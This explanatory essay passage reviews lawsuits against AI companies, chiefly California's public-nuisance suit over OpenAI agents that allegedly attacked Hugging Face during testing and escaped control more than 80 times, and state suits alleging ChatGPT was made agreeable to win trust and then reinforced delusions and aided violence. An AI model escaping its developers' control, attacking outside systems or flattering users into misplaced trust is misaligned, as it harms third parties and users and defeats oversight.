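Negligence law already exists, which is a great practical advantage over the alternatives. It applies to new technologies without a vote in Congress, where none of the three AI bills has become law. It can also cover harms that no regulator thought to list. It seems best suited to common, limited harms such as bad medical advice, where the claimants are alive and the defendants can pay, and worst suited to the catastrophes people most fear from an AI race.

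### The lawsuits now before the courts

The most ambitious suits by governments and campaigners avoid the difficulties of negligence by relying on other kinds of law. (The Raines' private suit does include a negligence claim, along with strict product liability.)

| Suit | Legal basis | What the plaintiffs want | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 2026 | Deceptive practices and harm to users | Outside safeguards on new models, and no ChatGPT for minors | Request for an order pending in mid-November |
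| Eight states v. OpenAI, 14 October | Consumer protection laws | Penalties and safeguards for ChatGPT | Pending in mid-November |
| Four nonprofits v. five AI companies, 12 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | A halt to new frontier models | No ruling reported by 13 November |
| California v. OpenAI, 16 November | Public nuisance and unfair competition, including deception | Court-ordered changes, penalties and surrender of profits | No ruling reported by 23 November |

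#### California

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares. California can ask a judge to remove such a danger before it does more damage, without proving what any one injured person lost. An ordinary negligence claim can rarely achieve this. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* still depends on ideas from negligence. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It attributes this to a culture that puts growth and rapid development first. If California can prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, the conduct would be closer to recklessness.

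The deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models in secure environments with constant monitoring. California also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about three minutes at its November run rate. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, and with a million misled customers the total could reach $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

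OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and would keep working with the attorney general. His point about other laboratories is a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but as a defence it resembles the tugboat owners' argument that other tugs had no radios either. A week after filing the suit, Bonta was still accusing the company of having "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

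The outcome of a public nuisance claim is hard to predict. California won one against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioid painkillers, partly because it did not want judges to regulate the sale of lawful products. OpenAI could make the same objection, although its agents attacked a company that had never agreed to take part in the test.

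#### The suits over ChatGPT

Eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October, accusing it of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abusing that trust. They say ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arizona and seven states with Republican attorneys general: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Democrats such as Bonta are therefore not the only officials pressing for more care.

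OpenAI answered that it has stronger protections for young people than many competitors, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It said it would rather work with the states on rules for the whole industry than on rules for one company. Industry-wide rules are also consistent with the theory of races, in which a burden on one developer helps its rivals. But OpenAI faces eight lawsuits, which give it other reasons to prefer new rules.

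These suits could be expensive. They follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A payment of that size would be about a quarter of OpenAI's annual revenue at its November rate, which is large enough to influence how a company designs a chatbot.

Florida had sued first, in June. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in September the state asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing models without safeguards run by outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after this request and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The lawsuit was probably not the original reason for this extra care, since OpenAI's largest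 planned training run was already on hold in late August because of the Hugging Face attack.

#### The suit to stop new models

In the most far-reaching suit, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) are asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new frontier models. They argue that California's unfair competition law prohibits several activities, including recursive self-improvement, building superintelligence and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. They also object to the companies treating this development "as inevitable", and so to the claim that companies and countries will keep developing AI.

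Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Such statements make it hard for the companies to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. But they don't prove that any particular model is unsafe, and if a court relied on them too heavily, executives would learn not to voice their worries.

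The nonprofits must also show that they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats these models create (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had sued an insurer, so the nonprofits' claim may meet this requirement. They will find it much harder to persuade one state judge to halt an industry while Congress is still debating how to regulate it.

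Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. If the nonprofits won, the order would apply to all five companies, so none would lose ground to the others, though developers in China could continue. Four of the five are also defendants in the antitrust suit over slowing down, so one court could order them to stop while another forbids them from agreeing with each other to do so.
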